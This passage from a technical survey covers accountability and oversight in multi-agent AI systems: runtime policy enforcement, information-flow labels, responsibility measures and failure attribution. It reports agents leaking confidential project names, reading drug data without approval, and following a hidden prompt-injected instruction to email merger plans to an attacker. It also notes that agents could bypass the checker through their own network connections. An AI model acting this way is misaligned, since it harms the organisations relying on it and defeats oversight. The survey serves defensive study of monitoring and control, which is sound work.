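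Words that call for judgement are the hardest problem. The insurer's rule counts "material" exceptions, so a person or a system has to decide which exceptions are material. If the insurer uses a language model similar to the one in the workflow, both may well make the same mistake, and the check will miss it. Kurady and colleagues want the second interpreter to be independent and to work from the text of the policy rather than from past decisions, but they do not test how to achieve this.

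### Whether the insurance case was a breach

In the insurance case, the supervisor should put back only the exceptions that a component removed by judgement, because Kurady and colleagues exclude genuine corrections from their definition of authority creep. Recounting the original list would treat every removal as a mistake. The expired certificate counts as one exception either way, so the application reaches three only if at least two of the three removals were judgement calls.

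The floor area was one, so the answer depends on the other two removals:

| Merged locations | Past loss | Exceptions that should count | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement call | Judgement call | 4 | Yes |
| Correction | Judgement call | 3 | Yes |
| Judgement call | Correction | 3 | Yes |
| Correction | Correction | 2 | No |

If the two locations were one property and the past loss was already on file, there was no breach. The final count of one was too low, but the correct count of two would not have sent the application to a senior person either.

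Extraction flags *candidate* exceptions, while the rule counts *material* ones, so the insurer must have expected some filtering in between. If it approved the materiality component to decide what counts towards escalation, even the removal of the floor area may fit the policy's purpose. But if it approved the component only to clean up data, nobody had authorised the component to decide that the floor area shouldn't count. To tell which is true, the supervisor would need the document in which the insurer approved the component as well as the exceptions, so the trail should link to that document.

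### Rules that only another department knows

In the insurance case, a single organisation had all the facts. A joint breach can also happen because an agent has no information about the rule it is about to break.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, give the example of a secret project called Titan. A research and development agent makes a routine entry in an internal log, saying it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. A marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, reads the log and drafts an email about recent improvements. Only the research department's records show that a confidentiality agreement covers the name Titan. Wu and Gong call this a context-fragmented violation, meaning a sequence of actions that is forbidden given all the records together, even though each action is allowed given the records of the agent that took it.

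They prove that no check limited to one department's records can reliably catch these violations. Two companies' marketing departments could have identical records even though Titan is secret at one company and was announced last month at the other. A check that reads only those records must give the same answer in both cases, so it will either allow a leak at the first company or block a harmless email at the second. A more capable model would have the same problem, although it might be cautious enough to ask someone.

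Their solution is to attach a label to the data when it leaves the research department. A small program beside each agent, called a sidecar, intercepts the agent's messages and tool calls. The example then goes as follows:

1. The research sidecar attaches a signed label to the log entry, which identifies Titan as the source and forbids an external audience.
2. The marketing agent reads the entry and tries to send its email to customers.
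3. The marketing sidecar pauses the email and asks the research sidecar whether information from Titan may go to an external audience.
4. The research sidecar answers "false", and the marketing sidecar blocks the email.

Marketing never finds out why Titan is restricted. The label also stays attached when an agent rewrites the text, because it is based on where the text came from. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" might become "Improved login security" after two summaries, and a keyword filter would not flag it. The signature should also prevent the kind of relabelling that defeated the label guard in X's experiment.

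### How well travelling labels work

Wu and Gong tested the system on 200 artificial scenarios, of which 160 contain a violation and 40 are legitimate. In the table, precision is the share of blocked scenarios that were violations, recall is the share of violations blocked, and F1 combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score. The last row is calculated from the 160/40 split.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
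|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 judging one action at a time | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Full system with travelling labels | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The same system without the labels | Not given | Not given | 0.53 |
| Blocking everything | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The labels matter, since the score drops sharply without them. But F1 is a poor measure here, because four fifths of the scenarios are violations and a system that blocked everything would score higher than GPT-5.4. The full system's figures imply that it blocked about 11 of the 40 legitimate scenarios, while the keyword rules and GPT-5.4 blocked none. In a real company, where nearly all emails are presumably legitimate, that false-alarm rate would be intolerable.

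The paper also includes a study in which 24 security engineers, developers and compliance officers estimated that the system would block fewer than 2% of legitimate operations. Their estimate offers limited reassurance because they had reviewed 30 correct blocks, 10 correct approvals and 10 ambiguous cases, but no clear false alarms.

Without the labels, models often committed violations. Wu and Gong gave each of eight models the same scenarios, with instructions to carry out the task and only the rules that the agent's own department would know. Claude Opus 4.6 committed a violation in 13.8% of the risky cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 97.5%. With the labels, the rates for all eight fell to between 3.1% and 6.2%. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by type of violation implies a rate of only about 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 without the labels. Still, it is plausible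 that a model told to carry out a task will break rules it hasn't been given.

Travelling labels also depend on good records. In a related test with single agents, Wu and Gong randomly removed people and documents from the company records that a checker used (*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, 2026). The checker caught every violation when the records were complete, but only about 52% on average when half the entries were missing. It caught 40% when every entry was present but the information on who may see what, such as whether a contact is internal or external, was left out. An insurer or any other company would probably gain more from keeping these records up to date than from writing cleverer checks.

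### When no department holds the decisive fact

Wu and Gong also offer a completeness theorem, which looks much stronger than their benchmark result. If every security constraint appears in at least one department's records, and all the relevant labels reach the sidecar that makes the decision, the system catches every violation that a central checker with all the records would catch.

This doesn't cover every joint breach. Suppose the travel department lets agents tell outsiders which city the directors are visiting, and the property department lets them mention that the company plans a new factory. The factory's location is secret, but an email containing both facts may reveal it. The sidecar asks both departments, and both say yes. The email goes out because the algorithm blocks it only if at least one department says no.

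The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the constraint is in one department's records, and concludes that those records and the proposed action are enough to reveal the violation. That is true of "Titan must stay internal", but not of a rule that applies only when facts from two departments are combined. The insurance case has the same difficulty, because each component could truthfully report that its own removal was allowed.

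The prototype's code contains a short list of forbidden pairs, such as salary data with personal information. The prototype caught 95% of the benchmark's cases in which harmless pieces of information become sensitive when combined. But someone has to think of each pair in advance, and Wu and Gong leave a more general method to future work.

The theorem also assumes that extra facts never turn a "block" into an "allow". Many real rules have exceptions that do this, such as "unless the legal department has approved it". A sidecar that couldn't see the approval would block an email that the company had cleared.

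### What accumulating labels do to useful work

The safest way to combine labels is to give every output all the labels of its inputs. But once an agent has read one confidential document, everything it produces is labelled confidential, and so is everything produced by agents that read its output. Security researchers call this label creep. *APPA* (2026) proves that a label which can only gain restrictions eventually reaches its most restrictive value and stays there.

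Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far a better arrangement of agents can reduce the problem. They simulated networks of agents passing labelled data, without using language models. In the main comparison, five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls each, and they measured how many calls ended up with a "sensitive" label.

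Direct connections between all the agents worked best. When four calls brought in sensitive data, routing messages through a central coordinator added about five percentage points to the share of restricted calls. This is a drawback of the usual arrangement of a main agent with several sub-agents. Concentrating sensitive tools in a few agents and spreading the work over more agents both helped, although the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement eliminated label creep. This is partly because the simulation had no way to remove a label, but the result supports the paper's argument that companies need a safe way to do so.

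The loss of useful work can be severe. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks where an attacker has hidden instructions in some of the data. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and every version repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results as a basic defence.

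| Additional guard | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Accumulating labels | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Rules about the origin of each action and its details | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Accumulating labels stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also blocked half of the agent's legitimate work. The more precise rules allowed an action if the user had asked for it and its target came from an acceptable source, even if the agent had also read something untrustworthy. These rules restored more than half of the lost work and gave almost the same protection.

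Another approach keeps only the labels of inputs that affected the output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs did so from the model's internals. For an agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a miss would do. That miss rate might be fine for routine correspondence, but a company probably wouldn't accept it for Titan.

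### Checking the rules during a run

The more precise rules came from FORGE, a system that Palumbo and colleagues first published in February 2026. Its rules can refer to everything that led up to an action. FORGE is therefore a counterexample to the statement in *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), published two months later, that every practical enforcement mechanism known to its authors checks individual actions against fixed rules.

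As the agents work, FORGE builds a graph of events (messages, tool calls and tool results) and links each event to the earlier ones it may depend on. It links a model's reply to every message in the model's input, since it can't determine which ones the model used. When an agent proposes an action, FORGE pauses the action and waits until the graph is up to date. It then follows the links backwards, across agents if necessary, much as the supervisor traced the router's decision, but before the action takes effect.

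FORGE follows links rather than the order of events, so it should not block an email just because an unconnected agent opened a secret file moments earlier.

The rules are in Datalog, a language for database queries. In slightly simplified notation, a rule against leaking secrets looks like this:

Tainted(e) if UntrustedInput(e)

Tainted(e) if DependsOn(e, d) and Tainted(d)

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

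An event is tainted if it is an untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Because the second line refers to itself, the taint spreads through any number of steps. Similar lines define HasSecret. The final line blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted and secret material. In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini read a document with a hidden instruction to send merger plans to an attacker. When only a prompt told it not to leak data, it followed the hidden instruction in all five runs. With this rule, FORGE blocked the email in all five.

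If any rule denies an action, FORGE blocks it even if another rule would allow it, and returns the reason so the agent can correct the problem and try again. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a team of agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems and must get approval before reading US drug-label data. With only prompt instructions, the agents read the data without approval 40 times in 15 runs. With FORGE, they never did. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE. Runs averaged 67 seconds with FORGE and 59 without it, mostly because blocked agents had to go back for approval.

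FORGE guarantees that no action will break a rule, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the graph contains every relevant event and link. Agent code that opens its own network connection, for example, could escape the check. The guarantee also covers only the rules as written. If a company uses a language model to translate its handbook into Datalog and the model leaves out a clause, FORGE will enforce the incomplete version.

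Rules like these could prevent most of the joint breaches that Kurady and colleagues describe. FORGE can add up quantities. In one demonstration, it stopped a coding agent from making further edits once more than 1,000 lines of changes were waiting for a security scan. A similar rule could block the third $90 purchase, although a daily limit that covers several sessions would need the total from a purchase ledger. In the past-losses example, the insurer could attach the $250,000 rule to the quote, so the check runs after all the documents have arrived.

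For the application with four exceptions, a rule could collect every exception in the history of the router's decision. If there were three or more and no senior person had approved the removals, FORGE would block the decision not to escalate. A person would then decide, before the insurer went ahead rather than weeks later, whether the removals were corrections. People would also have to review applications where every removal was correct. The insurer could reduce this extra work by exempting removals that software can verify, such as removals of exact duplicates.

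Context collapse is harder to express as a rule. A Datalog rule can require that the underwriter opened the original submission, but not that a summary kept the important facts. FORGE allows a rule to call a language model, and Palumbo and colleagues used one to stop a personal assistant from revealing why someone was unavailable for a meeting. An insurer could similarly have a model compare the final packet with the original submission. FORGE would then guarantee that the comparison took place, but not that the model got it right.

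## Working out which agents were responsible

A supervisor who concludes that the application with four exceptions was a joint breach still has to decide what to change. That depends on which agents were responsible, and "responsible" can mean acting last, contributing to the outcome or deserving blame. In the insurance case, the answer depends on which meaning is used, assuming that all three removals were judgement calls and all four exceptions should have counted.

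| Question | Answer in the insurance case | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted last? | The escalation router | The order of events in the trace |
| Who contributed to the outcome? | Normalization, loss reconciliation and materiality classification | What would have happened if they had acted differently |
| Who is to blame? | Possibly none of the components | What each one was allowed to do, what it could have known, and who set those limits |

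Knowing that the router acted last is of little use, because it applied its rule correctly to the count it received. The three components that removed exceptions contributed, but each stayed within its approved scope. The blame may belong to whoever approved the three scopes without checking what they allowed together. Legal responsibility is a separate matter, as Shah and Kathrotia point out.

### The "but for" test

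A common test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without a particular action. The supervisor can apply it here by recalculating the count.

| Removals that take place | Exceptions that reach the router | Does a senior person see the application? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | Yes |
| Any one | 3 | Yes |
| Any two | 2 | No |
| All three | 1 | No |

In fact, all three removals took place. Undoing any one would still have left only two exceptions, which is below the threshold, so none of them passes the test. But they can't all be irrelevant, because undoing any two would have sent the application to a senior person.

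Looking at each removal separately doesn't help either, because any one of them on its own would have left the count high enough for escalation. Loss reconciliation took the count below the threshold only because it ran second.

The router does count as a cause under the "but for" test, because a senior person would have seen the application if the router had escalated it despite the low count. The test therefore identifies the router as a cause, even though it followed the rule exactly, and excludes the three components that changed the count.

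### Two measures of responsibility

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides an outcome among the participants who produced it. Imagine adding the removals one at a time, in every possible order. A component's Shapley value is the share of orders in which its removal turns an escalated application into one that nobody escalates. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, uses a formula of this kind for AI agents:

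Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include component i, and n is the number of components. In the insurance case, v(S) is 1 if the removals made by group S would be enough to prevent escalation, and 0 otherwise.

Normalization makes a difference only when exactly one other component has already removed an exception. This happens in two groups, one containing loss reconciliation and the other containing materiality classification. Each group has a weight of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, so normalization's Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for each of the other two components.

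The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure, the degree of responsibility. It depends on how close an action was to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. An action that passes the "but for" test needs no other changes, so its degree of responsibility is 1. If no set of changes would make the outcome depend on the action, its degree is 0.

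One other change is enough to make normalization decisive. If loss reconciliation had kept the past loss, the router would have received two exceptions and still not escalated. If normalization had then also kept the locations exception, the count would have reached three and the router would have escalated. So k = 1, and normalization's degree of responsibility is 1/2. By symmetry, the other two components also have a degree of 1/2.

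The three degrees add up to more than 1 because they are not shares of the blame. A degree of 1/2 means that the component was one change away from being decisive.

### What the numbers can and cannot tell a supervisor

Both measures treat the three components equally, whatever order they ran in, which should stop the supervisor from singling out loss reconciliation. Shapley values suit dividing something up, such as the cost of reviewing old applications. The degree of responsibility is better for judging how much else would have had to change.

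However, both depend on choices that the supervisor makes before doing any arithmetic.

| Assumption | Shapley values | Degrees of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| All three removals were judgement calls, and the router is a fixed rule | 1/3 for each removal | 1/2 for each removal |
| Removing the past loss was a correction, and the other two were judgement calls | 1/2 for each of the other two | 1/2 for each of the other two |
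| All three were judgement calls, and the router counts as a participant | 1/6 for each removal, 1/2 for the router | 1/2 for each removal, 1 for the router |

In the last row, the router gets the highest score on both measures, although it did nothing wrong. The formulas don't take into account whether a component exceeded its authority or whether a removal was justified, so the supervisor has to establish those facts separately.

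Chockler and Halpern also define an agent's degree of blame, which is its expected degree of responsibility given the information available to it before it acted. Suppose the information available to normalization implied a 10% chance that both later components would remove an exception, and a 90% chance that neither would. If neither did, the router would escalate and there would be no breach. Normalization's degree of blame would be 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.05, much lower than its responsibility.

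This is closer to the everyday idea of blame, but the probabilities are hard to get. A trail can show what information the harness gave an agent, but not what the agent expected other agents to do. The insurer's staff could probably have estimated how often the components remove exceptions, which is another reason to look at the people who approved the design.

Better records may not always make it possible to assign responsibility. Shah and Kathrotia cite an analysis of teams of humans and agents. It found that no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements at once when the team has enough autonomy and its interactions form a feedback loop. Audits and oversight don't fix this unless the organisation also restricts autonomy.

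### Tracing errors back through the graph

In the insurance case, the supervisor can settle the causal question with arithmetic because the router's rule is known and simple. Most failures can't be settled this way, so an investigator usually starts by tracing the provenance graph back from the bad outcome to find the steps that could have affected it.

This is quick, but it identifies only possible causes. In the insurance case, the list would include the extraction agent, which correctly flagged all four exceptions.

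*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of an error that the graph's links don't reveal. A team of agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The code returned the right answer, Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread it as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The graph connects all of these steps, but to find the error, someone has to compare what that agent received with what it passed on.

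BLADE uses a model to make that comparison, checking whether each agent used its source faithfully and within the task's requirements, and separating new errors from inherited and repaired ones. In Guo and colleagues' tests, knowing the links alone gave mixed results, but adding the comparisons improved the identification of the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs where they tried this. On three of the sets, checking only 13% to 23% of the hand-offs worked at least as well as checking them all.

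These comparisons would probably show nothing wrong in the insurance case, because materiality classification correctly used the floor-area discrepancy and the five-percent tolerance it received.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay tests a suspected cause more directly. The investigator restores the system to the moment before a step, replaces the step with a better one and lets the run continue. If the run now succeeds, the original step may have caused the failure. *AgenTracer* uses this method to label failed runs and trains a small model to recognise similar failures.

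Replaying a run requires a saved copy of everything the agents could read or change, and the replay must not repeat real actions such as sending an email. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids these difficulties by using a model to predict whether a small repair would have prevented the failure. This takes less work, but the prediction is not tested by running the agents again.

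The supervisor also has to decide whether to rerun the components that come after the changed step. Suppose normalization keeps the locations exception. If the supervisor leaves the later removals as they were, two exceptions reach the router, which does not escalate. But if the later components run again, loss reconciliation might use the second location and no longer treat the past loss as a duplicate. Three exceptions would then reach the router, and normalization would pass the "but for" test. Both methods are legitimate, but only the second includes the change's effect on later components, so the supervisor should record which one produced the result.

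### Why one replay is weak evidence

Language models can give different answers to the same input. Suppose an agent completes a task in half of its attempts. If an investigator takes a failed attempt, changes an irrelevant word and runs the task again, the new run will succeed about half the time, and when it does, the word will look like the cause of the failure.

The remedy is to replay the run several times both with and without the change. Even eight replays of each may be too few, because an agent with a true success rate of 50% will get two or fewer successes in eight attempts, or six or more, about 29% of the time.

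*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applies repeated replay to 47 failed coding runs on tasks that the agent passed 25% to 75% of the time. It continues each run many times from different points to estimate the chance of success from each. A sharp drop in that chance shows roughly where the run went wrong.

The runs were between 40 and 100 steps long, and the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through. In four runs it came within the first five steps. None of the 47 failures was caused by the last step alone, so the point where a failure becomes visible doesn't reliably show where it began.

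The results also show that a "decisive step" can be imprecise. The paper gives an interval for each one, and in some runs the chance of success declined gradually instead of dropping suddenly. In two failed runs on the same task, a change to the web framework Django, one had a sudden drop within the first five steps and the other had a gradual decline. An investigator can therefore expect replay to identify a stretch of the run, and sometimes no single mistake.

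The router is an exception because it is fixed software. It makes the same decision every time it receives the same list, so one replay of that step is enough.

### Asking a model to find the decisive error

Replays are expensive, so many researchers have tried giving the log of a failed run to a model and asking it to find the error. The best-known test of this is the Who&When benchmark from 2025, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Software designed the teams in 126 of the runs, and people designed the team in the other 58. Human annotators labelled one responsible agent and one decisive step in each run, where the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

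The benchmark's creators had a model look for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, and repeatedly halving the part of the log that might contain the error. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best method found the labelled step in only 14.2% of cases.

Its successor, *Who&When Pro* (2026), is much larger, with 12,326 failed runs. Each one repeats part of a successful run exactly, up to an injected error. According to *ReCast* (2026), a run was kept only if the error turned success into failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known from the start, so nobody has to judge it afterwards.

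Results had improved a lot by late 2026. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, without special attribution software. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate system with three Chinese models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max.

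DeFA builds a graph of how steps use earlier instructions and results. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and uses a model to judge which correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web-browsing agent retrieved the right data at step 12, but another agent overlooked one film at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the one to correct.

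| Test runs | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, software-designed teams | Simple prompts, five models (Zheng and colleagues) | 43–52% |
| Who&When, human-designed team | Simple prompts, five models (Zheng and colleagues) | 25–39% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | Whole log in one prompt, three models (Deng and colleagues) | 15–18% |
| Who&When, all 184 runs | DeFA, same three models | 49–53% |
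| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Whole log in one prompt, same three models | 68–72% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA, same three models | 76–80% |

The same three models, using the same simple method, found the exact step in about one in six runs on Who&When and about two in three on Who&When Pro. The choice of test runs therefore mattered more than the choice of method, so the difference between 15% and 80% in the table doesn't show progress. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on Who&When Pro's single-agent runs as nearly saturated and leaves them out of its own test. A company can't assume that an 80% result on injected errors will carry over to its own failures.

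DeFA identified the right agent in 69% to 72% of runs on Who&When and 75% to 85% on Who&When Pro, although only 89 of the 300 Pro runs counted for this measure. It identified the type of error in 34% to 41% of the Pro runs.

DeFA may also have less of an advantage over the single prompt when a supervisor is going to read the log anyway and needs a place to start. On Who&When, DeFA came within three steps of the labelled error in 69% to 72% of runs, and the single prompt did so in 61% to 73%. Three steps is a generous margin, though, because the runs by software-designed teams average only nine steps.

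Small differences between methods mean very little when the test sets have so few runs. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the human-designed team are consistent with a test set of 28 runs, in which each run accounts for 3.6 percentage points. Liao and colleagues report beating the previous best result on the full set of 58 runs by 3.45 percentage points, a difference of two runs.

Zheng and colleagues also found that a model may hold more information than its answer shows. With their prompts, the small model Qwen 7B found the right step in at most 14.3% of runs by software-designed teams. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activations found it in 47.6%. The classifier was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may have learned some patterns specific to that benchmark. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted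 model rarely have.

### How reliable the labels are

Some of the answers that Who&When counts as correct are doubtful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that the harness crashed in 26 of the 58 runs by the human-designed team. In 25 of them, the harness then supplied a fallback answer. The benchmark attributes four of these failures to the coordinating agent and the other 21 to another agent, usually the web browser. An attribution method that correctly identified the harness as the cause would be scored as wrong.

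An evidence trail should record the harness's own errors. If only agents appear in the log, both people and models are likely to blame an agent.

Experts can also disagree about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the MP-Bench project, in which three experts independently labelled 289 failed runs. They differed on the step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code.

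By contrast, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports strong agreement between its annotators. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.91 on 400 customer-service runs and 0.67 on 86 much longer coding runs. The instructions probably explain part of the difference from MP-Bench. TRAJDEBUG's annotators had to find the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, whereas MP-Bench's could mark any number of steps and received no guidance on what a correct run should look like. Annotators may therefore agree because they share a convention, even when other answers are reasonable.

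MP-Bench ranks steps by how many experts marked them. A supervisor could do something similar by asking several models, or the same model several times, and reading the steps that come up most often. This kind of repeated sampling recovered many of the experts' different views in a study by In and colleagues, who recommend it.

### When no single error was decisive

The idea of one decisive error fits joint breaches poorly. In the insurance case, correcting only one removal would not prevent the failure, so none of the removals meets the definition. The only single correction that would work is making the router escalate, against its own rule. A tool that has to name one agent will either name the router or choose more or less arbitrarily among the three removals.

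Who&When Pro excludes cases like this by design, because it keeps an injected error only if that error alone causes the run to fail. Every error in it therefore passes the "but for" test. CoEvo-RSI trains its attribution system only on runs that contain a single error. A high score in these tests is not evidence that a tool can recognise a joint breach.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to a failure, provided the step contains a recognisable error. Accepting a floor-area discrepancy within the approved tolerance might not be labelled, even if it contributed to the failure.

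In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) allow for more than one faulty agent, each with its own faulty steps and types of error. They tested this on Aegis-Bench, a collection of more than 9,000 runs in which several agents may be at fault, and measured performance with F1 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| What ASCon had to identify | F1 on Aegis-Bench |
|---|---|
| The faulty agents | 86.5 |
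| The types of error | 38.3 |
| Each faulty agent together with its type of error | 31.8 |

ASCon is much better at naming the faulty agents than at explaining what they did wrong. A supervisor needs the explanation too, because an agent that misread a document needs a different fix from one that ignored its instructions. ASCon's score for naming agents fell to 44.8 when Jiang and colleagues tried it on Who&When without retraining, so an organisation would have to test such a tool on its own runs before relying on it.

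A tool that could name several agents could at least give the right list in the insurance case: normalization, loss reconciliation and materiality classification. But a list doesn't show how the agents' actions combined. Three agents that each broke a rule independently would produce the same list as three that broke a rule only together. To tell these cases apart, the supervisor would still need the table of what happens after one, two or three removals.

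Good provenance records could help identify the responsible agents. DeFA has to infer from the text which steps depended on which, and mistakes are likely. When Jiang and colleagues gave ASCon links inferred by a model instead of the simple order of steps, the results were no better overall and sometimes worse. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that recorded links would supply this information directly, as such links did in their own tests on planted faults.

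### Influence graphs

Alqithami's Adaptive Accountability Framework assigns responsibility while the agents are still running. It builds an influence graph and uses it to decide which agents to penalise or restrict. The graph links an earlier event to a later one if a statistical method called a Granger test finds that the first helps to predict the second. Because the test doesn't establish causation, it may link two events that merely have a common cause.

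Alqithami gives a second formula for responsibility that is easier to compute than the Shapley value. It finds every path through the graph from an agent's actions to the event in question:

responsibility of agent i = (sum of 0.8^length over agent i's paths) / (sum of 0.8^length over all agents' paths)

Shorter paths therefore count for more. We treat the router as a fixed rule and assume that each removal influences the next component, in the order the components ran.

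| Component | Steps to the router's decision | Weight | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 3 | 0.512 | 26% |
| Loss reconciliation | 2 | 0.64 | 33% |
| Materiality classification | 1 | 0.8 | 41% |

Materiality classification gets the highest score only because it ran last. If the insurer reversed the order, normalization would get 41% for the same removal. When a rule counts things, the Shapley value is a better guide.

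The framework performed well in simulations with up to 100 agents, which learned by trial and error to share a limited resource or contribute to a common pot. When 10% of the agents were adversaries, the framework gave an adversary the highest responsibility score in 97% of the cases where it produced a score. Attribution also made the response more effective. In one setting with ten agents and no adversaries, the full framework reduced the rate of violations from 52% to 41%, but without attribution the rate stayed at 52%.

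These agents were not language models, and an adversary that breaks rules by itself is easier to identify than three components that each follow their instructions but together cause a breach. The 97% figure is therefore little help in predicting how well the framework would handle a joint breach.

### Attribution that answers a stated question

Supervisors often need only the answer to a specific question, such as which rule an agent relied on or where a number came from, rather than a general verdict on who was responsible. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes such a question as input and returns the step where the answer originated and the later steps that carried it forward.

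In one example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. If an auditor asks which policy justified the cancellation, the answer begins with the relevant rule. If the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, it begins with the customer's message. A method that ranks steps by their overall importance to the cancellation would mix the rule and the message. These questions are also useful when nothing has gone wrong, for example to check whether an agent is applying a new rule.

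Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, A3Bench, with 1,396 questions about the policy behind an action, the source of a detail, the spread of a failure or the origin of unsafe behaviour. Their system uses three small open models to analyse the log, so it doesn't need access to the model that acted. Each small model compares the real action with an alternative that leaves out the part in question, and measures which earlier steps make the real one more likely. If all three rank the same step first, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a larger model chooses from their top candidates.

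On 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best of the frontier models tested. It was also about 30% faster than the fastest of those models. The improvement is modest, and the system was still wrong more than a third of the time, so someone should check each proposed source against the log. This is much quicker than reading the whole run.

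The answers describe the visible history of a run, not what happened inside the model. If the system traces a cancellation to a particular rule, then in the log that rule supports the action, but it may not be what led the model to act.

For the insurance application, a supervisor could ask which rule led materiality classification to mark the floor-area discrepancy as immaterial. The answer should be the five-percent tolerance. Asking why the count fell from four to one would work less well, because that question has three sources and every question in A3Bench has exactly one labelled source. The supervisor would do better to get the list of removals from the provenance graph and ask about each one separately.

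## How supervisors use the trail and what they miss

A supervisor with an evidence trail still has to notice a breach, work out what happened and decide how to stop or repair it, usually with other alerts waiting. Experiments suggest that people who review agents' work miss many errors even when the evidence is on the screen.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the insurer runs a nightly check that recounts each application's exceptions from the original list. One morning it raises an alert showing that extraction flagged four exceptions in an application, the router received only one, and no senior person saw the application.

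| Stage | What the supervisor does | What the trail must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Decides how urgent the alert is | Both counts, the rule behind the alert, and whether the insurer has already sent a quote |
| Backward query | Finds where the exceptions disappeared | Links from the router's decision to the original list, and the removed exceptions |
| Comparison with policy | Decides whether there was a breach | The guidelines and approved scopes in force that day, and the evidence for each removal |
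| Decision | Pauses, revokes, reverses or escalates | The delegation chain, the earlier state of the application, and anything that later relied on it |
| Record | Writes down the decision and the reasons | A place for them in the same protected store |

Triage should take a minute or two. If no quote has gone out, the supervisor can hold the application with little disruption. If the insurer has already sold the policy, the alert is more urgent and the problem is harder to undo. The alert should include whether a quote has gone out or a policy has been sold, so that the supervisor doesn't have to open the full trace to judge its urgency.

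The backward query is quick if the links exist, but reading the old claim, the addresses and the floor-area figures takes longer. The supervisor also needs the guidelines from the day of the decision. If the insurer cut the floor-area tolerance from five percent to three last week, today's guidelines would make an older, permitted removal look like a violation.

The supervisor then has four main options:

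- *Pause.* The supervisor can hold this application, or stop a component from handling new ones during the investigation.
- *Revoke.* The supervisor can withdraw a component's permission to remove exceptions. The delegation chain shows what other work depends on that permission.
- *Reverse.* The supervisor can restore the exceptions and run the router again. This requires the earlier list, and a forward query to find everything that used the shortened one. The insurer can't unsend a quote, only correct it.
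- *Escalate.* The supervisor can send the application to a senior person, along with the original documents, since a summary may omit the facts that matter.

Here the supervisor would probably escalate first, because the rule may have required it all along. The next step is to search for other applications where the same components together took the count below three, because if the approved scopes caused the problem, it has probably happened before.

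The record of the decision should include who made it, when and why, which evidence they opened, and which version of the policy they applied. Dismissed alerts need a record too. If the supervisor closes this alert because two of the removals were corrections, a colleague can later check that reasoning, and the insurer can find out how often its supervisors dismiss real breaches.

### How many alerts are false

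The supervisor's workload depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Suppose that the insurer's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, that 10 of them contain a breach, and that the check detects 95% of breaches. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 1.2% of the other runs, the rate Nian and colleagues measured for their gateway on harmless calls.

True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alerts: 9,990 × 0.012 ≈ 120

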